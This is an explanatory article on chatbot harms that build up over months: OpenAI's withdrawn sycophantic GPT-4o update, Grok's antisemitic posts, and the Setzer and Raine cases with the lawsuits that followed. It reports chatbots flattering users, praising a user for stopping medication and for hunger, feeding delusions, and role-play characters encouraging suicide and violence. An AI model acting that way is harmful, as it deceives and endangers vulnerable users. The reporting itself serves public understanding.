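# Chatbot harms that build up over months and escape quick rollbacks

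## What technology leaders claimed about fixing AI problems

Chatbots are programs that answer written messages in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT, had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to Sam Altman, chief executive of its maker, OpenAI, in The Singju Post's *Transcript of OpenAI’s Sam Altman on the Future of AI*. People use chatbots for homework and code, and many also turn to them for companionship, advice and comfort. Some of the resulting faults appear for everyone at once, and the company can undo them in a few days. Others build up in one person's private conversations over weeks or months, and outsiders may learn of them only through a lawsuit or a newspaper.

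In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot flatter its users. That month Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT, took his own life. WBHM's *Their teenage sons died by suicide* reported that his parents had not known he was in crisis. In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, his father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee that the family got into Adam's phone about a week after his death, expecting to find bullying or trouble on social media, but found months of chats with ChatGPT. The family blames ChatGPT for his death, but OpenAI has denied causing it. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida who had grown attached to a Character.AI chatbot, had died fourteen months before Adam, and most people heard of him only when his mother sued.

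When an update makes software worse, engineers call the change a regression. The standard fix is a rollback, which restores the previous version. Slow harm is harm to a user that builds up over weeks or months of use and that nobody can trace to one update. A rollback does little for slow harm because there may be no earlier version without the problem.

Prominent people in the industry have argued for years that companies will find and fix AI safety problems through ordinary engineering as they build products and people use them. This routine-engineering claim may not cover harms that build up slowly, because the people making it were mostly talking about something else.

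### LeCun's turbojet

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the best-known version of the claim. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, according to LeCun and Manyika (2026) in *Learning Abstractions*. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he compared worries about the safety of future AI to asking in 1930, "How are you going to make a turbojet safe?" Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, he said, just as nobody has invented human-level AI. "Turbojets were eventually made incredibly reliable and safe," he said. According to Taylor (2023) in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, LeCun was explaining why AI would not take over the world, an idea he called "preposterously ridiculous".

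He made the same comparison at more length in an interview that year, TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said airliners became safe through "decades of fine tuning and careful engineering", and called AI safety "a complicated engineering problem that we haven't even begun to solve", since nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system. His claim was more modest than people often make it sound. He was saying that the engineering still had to be done, and that competent people would do it and would build in objectives that the system could not violate. He said current products posed no existential risk, but he did not claim that they were already safe in every respect.

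TIME's editors added a note to Yann LeCun's answer saying that thousands of passengers died in the trial and error behind modern aviation safety. He has conceded a similar point. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes him calling the road to safe AI "a process of iterative refinement" and acknowledging that "getting that slightly wrong may hurt some people", as happened with cars and airplanes. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises a later conference session in which he again used aircraft as the model, crediting their safety to regulation as well as careful engineering.

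In his interview with TIME, LeCun gave one everyday example. He said that Facebook's systems had automatically caught about 25% of hate speech five years earlier and that the share had since risen to 95%. The magazine's introduction to the interview noted that critics had intensely questioned how well these systems worked. Even if the figures are accurate, they describe posts that Meta could scan on its own platform and check against a written policy, with a measure it could try to improve every year. None of these statements is about a person whose state of mind worsens over months of talking to a machine.

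### Andreessen's infinitely patient companion

On 6 June 2023, a week before LeCun spoke in Paris, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the firm's site, a16z. In it, he set out to answer fears that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, cause crippling inequality and help bad people do awful things. He dismissed the extinction scenario as a "category error", a phrase that AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) highlighted.

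When Andreessen wrote about users' minds, he promised benefits. He wrote that every child would have an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful", a passage Fortune (2023) quoted the day after he published it. The sociologist Mark Carrigan (2024) noted in *Marc Andreessen’s vision of the digital daemon* that the essay also promised every person an assistant that doubled as coach, mentor and therapist. According to AIwire, Andreessen also wrote that talking to an empathetic AI friend helps people handle adversity. By September he expected everyone, starting with children, to have a constant AI companion, Hagy (2023) reported in *Billionaire VC Marc Andreessen welcomes the symbiotic AI future*.

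Andreessen described a program that stays beside a child through years of development, and he expected only good from it. Slow harm could build up in this kind of product. These passages don't describe how a bad tutor or therapist would be discovered or who would be responsible for fixing it, so they hardly count as a claim that routine engineering will fix AI problems.

### Altman and OpenAI on learning from release

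OpenAI calls its version of the claim iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting them based on what their use reveals. The main early text is *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay that Altman published on 24 February 2023. The essay defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Altman argued for releasing weaker systems first, so that nobody faces a "one shot to get it right" situation with a powerful one, and for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration".

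He warned of misuse, drastic accidents, social disruption, a race between developers and, at the extreme, a superintelligence whose goals diverge from people's. He also mentioned nearer problems, including bias and lost jobs, but not users' mental health. He wrote that OpenAI would change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, but his examples were malicious actors, economic upheaval and an unsafe race.

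Another 2023 statement, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety*, explains the policy by arguing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" because nobody can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. This is a good argument, and it applies rather well to slow harm, since a lab cannot easily simulate a six-month friendship between a lonely teenager and a chatbot. But if the lab cannot find the harm, users suffer it before anyone learns of it, and someone still has to notice it.

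In Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman told students that he was increasingly concerned about how to release more capable models responsibly, and that releases would have to become more granular. OpenAI restated its release policy in early 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which says that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". This text comes closer than the earlier ones to addressing effects on users' minds. Its account of misaligned AI includes systems that might "influence humans to take actions they would otherwise not", and it says that failures can be as limited as harm to one person. Those words could cover a slow harm, but the company's detailed examples were of problems such as scams, propaganda and the undermining of human control, and it did not promise to look for psychological damage.

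At the TED conference on 11 April 2025, Chris Anderson, the head of TED, asked Altman what would happen if people woke up one day to find the world ending, and whether OpenAI could shut things down quickly. Altman replied that companies learn to build safe systems by deploying them and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Altman had just named bioterrorism, cyberattacks and self-improving models as the big risks. In his Senate testimony, Raine pointed out that Altman said this on the day Adam died, and asked for whom the stakes were low.

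Raine's objection is fair, although strictly speaking he applied an answer about catastrophe to a different subject. Altman was describing how OpenAI learns about safety in general, and in the same exchange he defended the company by citing its record with roughly a tenth of the world's population. A product used by that many people can also do a lot of damage even if the average stakes are low. With 500 million weekly users, a failure that affects one user in a million each week affects 500 people a week.

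The one clear claim about mental health came on 14 October 2025, when Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now "safely relax the ...", as Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported. In the fuller text in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT boss claims to have now 'mitigated' mental health issues with AI*, he said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution, which made it less enjoyable for many users who had no such problems. Jon Keegan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* noted that Altman had announced a 120-day plan for new protections only a little over a month earlier. Altman's post treated harm to users' minds as a routine engineering problem that the company had identified and reduced with new tools, but it included no measurement that an outsider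 could check.

Three days later Altman spoke with the economist Tyler Cowen. The summary of the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* lists among their topics why accidental persuasion by AI worries Altman more than an intentional takeover. This is a concern about AI's effect on people's minds, but it is not a promise to fix the problem. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) later restated the general method for a different kind of product, models that work alone for long periods. It calls for combining tests before release with monitoring and the ability to pause or roll back.

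### The loop, and what each step needs

None of these statements lists the steps of iterative deployment one by one, but they imply five.

1. Release. The company gives the system to users, ideally a weaker version or a small group first. This needs stakes low enough that the first people to meet a fault can survive it.
2. Observe. Someone who can act on the fault learns of it. This needs a user who notices and complains, or monitoring that picks up the problem without a complaint, and it has to happen while there is still time to help.
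3. Attribute. The company connects what happened to something in its product. This needs records of the conversations, a comparison (before and after an update, or between users with and without a feature) and some idea of how many of these people would have come to harm anyway.
4. Fix. The company removes the cause. This needs an earlier version without the fault or a known way to build one, plus the willingness to lose some users or some of their enjoyment.
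5. Confirm. The company shows that the harm has fallen. This needs a measure chosen in advance, and it needs time. If a harm takes six months to develop, nobody can know from outcomes after one month that it has gone. Tests can show by then that the chatbot's replies have changed, which is a smaller finding.

Aviation, LeCun's favourite comparison, meets most of these needs. A crash becomes public within hours, investigators recover the wreckage and flight recorders, and regulators can ground every aircraft of the same type. A chatbot regression can look similar. Many people see the same odd behaviour in the same week, the release date suggests which update caused it, and the company still has the old version.

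*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), an essay on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that existing systems alone cannot make AI safe by default, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than the technology moves and technical safety work also takes time. The essay grants some truth to the idea that safety will "take care of itself" because customers will pay for it once they depend on AI. Its argument is about AI in general, but it also applies to chatbot harms that build up over months, where a correction can work and still arrive too late for the people who needed it.

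### Ratings, context and memory

How well the loop can handle a given harm depends partly on how chatbots work. A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. The developer then tunes it using ratings from people, who compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to predict which replies people will prefer, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A company can also use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give while they chat.

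A user rating such as a thumbs-up records whether someone liked a reply when they read it. People tend to like hearing that they are right, so tuning a chatbot on these ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's own interest. In early 2025, OpenAI acknowledged "the imperfections of human feedback" in general terms. Sycophancy also makes ratings less reliable for detecting harm, because a user whom the chatbot is encouraging in a bad idea may well click thumbs-up, which the company then takes as a sign of success.

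The model does not learn from a conversation while it is happening. With each new message, the system gives it the context, made up of the developer's instructions, the exchange so far and the new message, and the model writes a continuation. The context has a maximum length, so in a very long exchange the oldest parts may be dropped or kept only as a summary. The same version can therefore behave differently on the same day for someone who has asked a single question and someone who has three weeks of intimate talk in the context. A tester who types the worrying message into a new chat may get a sensible answer.

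A chatbot's memory feature stores facts about the user or searches old chats, then adds what it finds to new conversations. OpenAI had announced a stronger version the day before the TED interview, where Altman told the audience that "this model will get to know you over the course of your lifetime". He then described ChatGPT as a future companion and an extension of the user. Memory makes the cause of a reply harder to trace, since a reply in June may depend on something the user wrote in February to a version of the model that the company has since replaced. A rollback in June would change the model but leave the stored memories in place.

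## The ChatGPT update withdrawn within days in April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o. OpenAI had added it to ChatGPT in May 2024 and kept adjusting its personality and abilities. OpenAI withdrew the late April 2025 update in less than a week, which is probably the best example of iterative deployment working as its supporters say it does.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In that Friday's release notes, OpenAI promised better decisions about when to save memories, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds". Altman posted on X that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality", as Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence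 and personality* (2025) reported.

Users started complaining almost at once. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In a more serious screenshot, ChatGPT appeared to be "proud" of a user for deciding to come off medication, according to a BBC report cited in Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg finding that ChatGPT gave affirmations in praise of hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

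When someone told Altman that ChatGPT had been "very yes-man-like lately", he answered, "Yeah it glazes too much. will fix", NDTV reported. (Glazing is slang for heavy flattery.) On 27 April he wrote on X that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the chatbot's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Fortune.

Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the user's messages. That quickly reduced the flattery, but a prompt has only limited control over a model's behaviour. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, suggested that once a developer has tuned a model to be sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights, the numbers set by training, and new instructions cannot simply turn it off. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported his comment. On Monday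 28 April OpenAI therefore began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Altman announced on Tuesday that every free user had the older version again and paying users would probably have it later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

### OpenAI's two explanations

OpenAI had published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, by 30 April (Goldman, 2025). The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, train the model away from sycophancy and let more users test versions before release. Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but measuring it would not necessarily expose emotional dependence, since a dependent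 user may be very satisfied for months.

In a longer explanation on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that it had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a new reward signal, a score used in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

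An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while the user-rating signal gives the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. Training on the main signal alone favours honesty. If the developer gives the main signal 60% of the weight and user ratings 40%, the honest reply scores 6.8 and the flattering one 7.2, so training pushes the model towards flattery even if nobody intends it.

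Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something about the update was slightly off. The company released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it had liked it and the company had no release test for sycophancy.

In its 2 May post, OpenAI also said the model had gone beyond flattery to "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions, which raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. The company said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this use would become a larger part of its safety work. After the release revealed problems that its testing had missed, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to hold back future versions over personality or behaviour problems, even if user trials looked good.

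### Why the fault came to light so quickly

The update reached everyone within two days, so people could compare their impressions. The fault was also visible in a single reply. Readers need no background to see what is wrong with praising a soggy cereal cafe, and a user can post that exchange without revealing anything private, and may even enjoy doing so.

People could also compare the update with the version it replaced. They remembered how ChatGPT had talked the week before. OpenAI had not yet added the update to its API, which outside developers use to access its models, so developers could presumably still put the same question to the older version. OpenAI also had that version ready to restore.

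The repair was also easy to check, at least for crude flattery. After the rollback, Anna Stewart of CNN (2025) asked ChatGPT whether it thought she was a god. It allowed for a metaphorical sense but said that no evidence supports the idea that any human is literally a deity. We can learn little about long conversations from one question, though. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, asked what sycophancy tests would have shown had OpenAI run them, and whether the problem was really gone.

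The users who complained about the update were annoyed by its flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe them as OpenAI's most vocal users. Someone who believes the praise has no reason to post a screenshot complaining about it. Complaints led to a quick withdrawal in April because enough users did not believe the praise.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a similar experience in July 2025. Its chatbot Grok replies to people in public on X, and on 8 July it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to a weekend change in the system prompt, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI deleted that instruction on the same Tuesday. Its later apology blamed a different change, an update to the surrounding code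 on the night of 7 July that brought back old instructions and altered how Grok treated users' posts. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that this update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company then removed the code and, in the statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), thanked the X users whose feedback had helped to identify the problem. The two accounts disagree about the cause, but on either one a recent change had produced behaviour that anyone on X could see, and xAI could take the change out again.

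A company can sometimes detect a problem with an update without user complaints. On 6 June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its smaller o4-mini model that was less than a week old, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. This was faster than waiting for users to post screenshots. But an alarm that responds to an increase won't detect a harmful pattern that was just as common the month before.

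### What the rollback restored

OpenAI told users in its first explanation that they now had "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version dated from late March and was called GG internally. OpenAI's update log is consistent with that date, since the last GPT-4o update it lists before the April one is from 27 March.

There are good reasons to doubt that GG was sound. Altman had complained about "the last couple of" updates, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count GG among the sycophantic ones. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2 May post that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Admits That New OpenAI Updates Made ChatGPT’s Personality Insufferable*, wrote of "weeks of user complaints"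 before Altman's Sunday post, although the April update was only three days old by then.

*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, likewise argues that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some users' delusions for a while and that the April update made things much worse. Its author says he would love to know how often this happens. These accounts don't measure how sycophantic GG was, but they suggest that "more balanced" meant only more balanced than the version OpenAI had just withdrawn.

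The dates of two later-publicised cases make the doubt more serious.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 March | OpenAI releases the GPT-4o update that it will later restore |
| 11 April | Adam Raine dies |
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the faulty update |
| 28–29 April | OpenAI restores the March version |
| 6 May | Allan Brooks begins the exchange that leads to his delusion |

Adam died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the faulty update. Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto, came to believe during three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT that he had discovered a revolutionary kind of mathematics. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, says the conversation began on 6 May. He was using the free version of ChatGPT then, and OpenAI had returned free users to the older model a week earlier.

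So the April update cannot explain Adam's death, and withdrawing it did not protect Brooks. The March version was ChatGPT's default on both dates, but that does not prove it caused either outcome, since both might have happened with a different chatbot or with none. The rollback may still have protected other users, since by most accounts the April update was worse.

The fault may not have been specific to the March version either. The reporters gave excerpts from Brooks's exchange to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked each for the next reply. Both responded much as ChatGPT had, DT Next reports. The test was small, with fewer than 20 messages of context each time, and those messages included ChatGPT's earlier encouragement. Still, the result suggests that returning to a version of GPT-4o from before March might not have helped Brooks.

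GPT-4o remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days (Willison, 2025). It stayed in ChatGPT until February 2026, according to Wikipedia's *GPT-4o*, which also reports at least nine US lawsuits alleging that the model encouraged teenagers to end their lives.

The model's name covers a series of versions, though, so it is hard to connect a harm that developed over months to any one of them. OpenAI updated the model on 29 January and 27 March 2025. Someone who talked to it from New Year to mid-April would have used three versions, and even with a complete transcript, the company might not be able to identify an update to undo.

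## Sewell Setzer and Character.AI

Character.AI is an app for talking to invented characters. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built chatbots at Google, founded the company in November 2021 and opened the service to the public in September 2022, according to the *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2024) by Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother. Barron's *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself* (2025) reports that her lawsuit was the first in a US federal court to accuse an AI company of causing a user's death.

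### How the app works

Anyone can make a character. The maker types in a name, a short description and an opening line, and can add sample dialogue to show how the character talks. The company's language model then plays the role with these notes in its context. The maker writes none of the character's lines after the opening one and cannot read other people's chats with it, which only the user and the company can see.

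Setzer's favourite character was based on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess in *Game of Thrones*. Character.AI told the New York Times that another user had made it without permission from the rights holders, according to *Character.AI faces US lawsuit after teen's suicide*. Deleting that character would have left the underlying model and millions of other characters unchanged. One of them, "Psychologist", had received 78 million messages in a year by January 2024, The Decoder reported.

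Chats on Character.AI have no task to finish, so they have no natural place to stop. While the model prepares a reply, the screen shows three dots, as if someone were typing. A small notice tells users that everything the characters say is made up. Role play makes safety harder because a declaration of love or a threat may be part of the story. It also means that a character who breaks off to recommend a helpline spoils the fiction the user came for.

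Character.AI had about 20 million users by October 2025, about 10% of them under 18, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Until the summer of 2024, app stores listed it as suitable for children aged 12 and over. Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen has promised every child an infinitely patient AI tutor, led a $150 million investment in the company in March 2023. Barron reported that one of the firm's partners boasted that users spent an average of two hours a day on the platform.

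The founders had already argued with Google about releasing this kind of product. They told managers that all products have flaws at launch, which is close to the routine-engineering claim, but Google held their chatbot back. A former employee told Barron that the team had stopped the chatbot from answering direct requests for ways to commit suicide. But people in despair often speak indirectly, and the team found it much harder to make a chatbot respond well to hints and euphemisms. The project's head of safety, who had written a memo on such risks, then joined the founders at Character.AI, so at least one person at the company understood the problem before the app had any users. In an interview that Garcia quotes, Shazeer later said he had wanted to get the product to customers quickly and "let people figure out what it's good for".

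### Ten and a half months

Setzer began using the app on 14 April 2023, two weeks after his fourteenth birthday, according to the complaint. He tried many characters at first, including a teacher who turned a scene into sexual role play and a therapist he told that nobody loved him. By May or June his family noticed that he had become withdrawn and was spending more time alone in his bedroom. He also quit basketball. Over the summer he settled on Daenerys and talked to the character almost every day, often sexually. He told it that he was in love, and it replied in kind.

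On 31 August he received the first demerit of his school career. Barron reported that he had fallen asleep in class after a very long session the day before. During a family trip to the beach in September, he stayed in the hotel room with his phone while his younger brothers swam. He received two demerits that month and seven in October, for lateness, talking and leaving class without permission.

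In September he also told a therapist character that he was thinking of killing himself. The character begged him not to and suggested he talk to family or friends, or contact a suicide hotline. He replied, "You really don't understand."

His parents found him a therapist, whom he saw five times in November and December, according to Garcia. The therapist, who didn't know that Setzer used Character.AI, diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder and recommended less social media. Around this time he started paying $9.99 a month for the premium version with a card his parents had given him for snacks. He also began writing about "coming home" to Daenerys, and the character asked him to come home quickly.

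On 23 February 2024 Setzer talked back to a teacher, and his parents took away his phone until the end of the school year. In his journal that day he described how painful it was to have the character "Dany" always on his mind. His mother learned only later that he had tried to reach the app on her Kindle and her work computer. On 28 February he found the phone and told the character that he could come home right now. It replied, "please do, my sweet king". He died that night.

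### What the chats show

His parents, school and therapist all noticed that something was wrong, but none of them had seen the chats. The day after he died, a detective told his mother that the last app open on his phone was Character.AI, which she had never heard of.

Much of this chronology is well documented. The school issued the demerits, the police examined the phone, and Garcia recovered some of the conversations by resetting the password to his account. It is harder to establish her central allegation that Character.AI made her son dependent by design, caused his depression and led to his death. The order of events fits her account, since he withdrew within weeks of starting to use the app. It would also fit if he was becoming depressed for other reasons and used the app more because of it. Both explanations could be true, and a single case with no comparison is not enough to separate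 them.

In *Can A.I. Be Blamed for a Teen's Suicide?*, the New York Times report that made the case widely known, Roose (2024) cautioned that teenagers' mental health problems rarely have a single cause. He wrote that doctors had diagnosed Setzer with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child, though his mother said he had never had serious mental health problems before. Roose also wrote that Setzer knew Daenerys was not a real person, whereas Garcia alleges that he lacked the maturity to understand this. A person can know that a character is software and still organise his life around it, so this disagreement may matter less than it seems.

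The character's responses to Setzer's talk of suicide were mixed. In one conversation, Daenerys asked him whether he had been considering suicide. When he doubted that what he had in mind would work, the character answered, "That's not a reason not to go through with it", according to the complaint. ABA Journal's *Her teenage son killed himself after talking to a chatbot* reported that elsewhere it told him "don't even consider that!" In an exchange that Roose printed, the character said it would not let him hurt himself or leave, and that it would die if it lost him. He answered that maybe they could die together.

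That exchange shows why it would be misleading to count the replies that discouraged suicide. Daenerys did object, but as a jealous lover inside the story, which gave him another reason to feel that they belonged together. The final exchange quoted in the complaint does not mention suicide explicitly, and it looks alarming only alongside the months of earlier conversation. A stranger reading only those lines would probably see a boy telling his girlfriend that he was on his way.

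In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), his mother told a Senate subcommittee that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him that it was not human and that he should talk to a person who could help. This may be true of the Daenerys character, but the therapist character did mention a hotline in September 2023. The app lets users edit a character's replies, and some of the recovered chats are labeled "edited". Garcia acknowledges that she cannot tell what the edited replies originally said, and expects the company to have the originals.

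### From the first message to the ban on open-ended chat

| Date | Event | Time from Setzer's death |
|---|---|---|
| 14 April 2023 | He starts using Character.AI | 320 days before |
| 28 February 2024 | He dies | |
| About July 2024 | The app's age rating rises from 12+ to 17+ | 4 to 5 months after |
| 22 October 2024 | Garcia sues | 237 days after |
| 23 October 2024 | The New York Times reports the case and Character.AI announces safety features | 238 days after |
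| 19 December 2024 | Character.AI announces further protections for teenagers | 295 days after |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open-ended chat for under-18s | 609 days after |

OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within a week of releasing it. Setzer used Character.AI for more than ten months before he died, and almost eight more months passed before the public heard of him. Garcia spent the first two of those months going through her son's accounts, and then had to find lawyers willing to take the case. She is a lawyer and had access to his account, but another parent might never have found the chats.

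It is unclear exactly when Character.AI began to respond. In October 2024 it said it had introduced new safety measures over the previous six months, so some came before the lawsuit, but that doesn't establish whether Setzer's death prompted them. The features it announced on 23 October included better detection of messages that broke its rules and a notice about time spent on the app, according to Decrypt's *Character AI Imposes New Safety Rules After Teen User Commits Suicide* (2024). The notice appears after an hour, according to ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* describes another feature that responded to keywords related to suicide.

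A keyword alert could have caught the conversation in which Setzer said outright that he thought about killing himself. It would probably have missed "come home", the kind of indirect language that had troubled the engineers at Google years before.

In December 2024 the company, by then facing several suits, promised more protection for teenagers, AFP reported in *Facing teen suicide suits, Character.AI rolls out safety measures* (2024). It had developed a separate model for under-18s with stricter filters and more conservative replies, according to The News International's *Character.AI introduces safety measures amid teen suicide lawsuits*. The separate model looks like routine engineering and could well have prevented the sexual role play, but it doesn't settle whether a teenager can become dependent on a character that never says anything improper.

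Ten months later, the company stopped offering open-ended chat to minors. SiliconANGLE quoted it as saying that regulators and news reports had raised questions about how such chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was acknowledging that there may be a harm that better filters cannot remove. By then, the US Federal Trade Commission was examining Character.AI and six other companies over their chatbots' effects on children, Fortune (2025) reported.

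There is a good case for the ban. If the danger lies in the relationship that builds up over months, a company that cannot reliably recognise dangerous relationships can at least stop offering companionship to children. But the ban works only if the company knows who is under 18, and Garcia says her son once opened a new email account to get back onto the app against his parents' wishes. The ban also does nothing for lonely adults. Bethanie Maples, a Stanford researcher whom Roose interviewed, did not think AI companionship was inherently dangerous, but saw evidence of danger for depressed and chronically lonely users and for people going through change, as teenagers often are.

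Suddenly cutting off access may also be risky. Setzer died five days after his phone was taken away, and Garcia's complaint links his death to losing access to the app. The ban applied to roughly two million users, some of whom were presumably as attached as he was.

### The court's ruling of May 2025

Character.AI expressed condolences to the family and declined to discuss the litigation. In court it argued that the US Constitution's First Amendment protected its characters' words as speech and therefore barred all of Garcia's claims. It compared the case to one from the 1980s in which parents blamed an Ozzy Osbourne song for their son's suicide. It also argued that product liability law didn't cover the app because it was a service, and that the company had no special relationship with Setzer that would create a duty to protect him. Google, which Garcia had also sued, told the ABA Journal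 that it had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

In an order filed on 21 May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would be enough for a legal claim, so the court did not decide whether Garcia's account was accurate.

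On speech, Judge Anne Conway first accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, much as a beer seller can challenge a law on behalf of customers. But she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech." They had noted that courts protect video games and social media, and Conway considered the reasons for that protection. Games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and a platform makes an expressive choice when it decides which posts to carry. She cited a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a human being has made any such choice when an AI system determines on its own what to remove. Conway was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech at this stage, though she could have decided differently later with more evidence.

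Conway separated the app from the ideas in it when she ruled on product liability. Courts generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, but a Florida court had treated the Lyft ride-hailing app as a product when a man said that its design had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway applied the same reasoning to Character.AI. Garcia could sue under product liability over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the humanlike mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content, but not over the ideas that the characters expressed.

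This division suits slow harm fairly well, since it directs attention to features that affect a user over months rather than to any one reply. It is difficult to apply to a chatbot, though. Conway wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects, but the chatbot reached Setzer through words, and a trial would have had to decide how much of the damage came from the design and how much from what the characters said.

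She also found that the defendants had a legal duty because, by releasing the app, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control. She kept Google in the case because Garcia alleged that it had contributed technology to the app and knew about the dangers. She rejected only the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress, which in Florida typically requires offensive physical contact. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) called the ruling the first of its kind.

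### Five settlements and no trial

Other families had sued by then or did so soon after. In Texas, two families accused Character.AI of psychologically abusing children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot had told one of the children to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time, Fortune reported. Anyone who saw that message would recognise it as a fault, as with the praise for the soggy cereal cafe, but it appeared in a private chat, and a child who agrees with such a message has little reason to show it to anyone. In Colorado, the family of Juliana Peralta also sued, claiming that the company's chatbots had harmed a child.

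Conway had set Garcia's trial for November 2026, but in January 2026 Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle her case and four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Associated Press (2026) reported that court documents did not disclose the terms and that judges still had to approve the agreements. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

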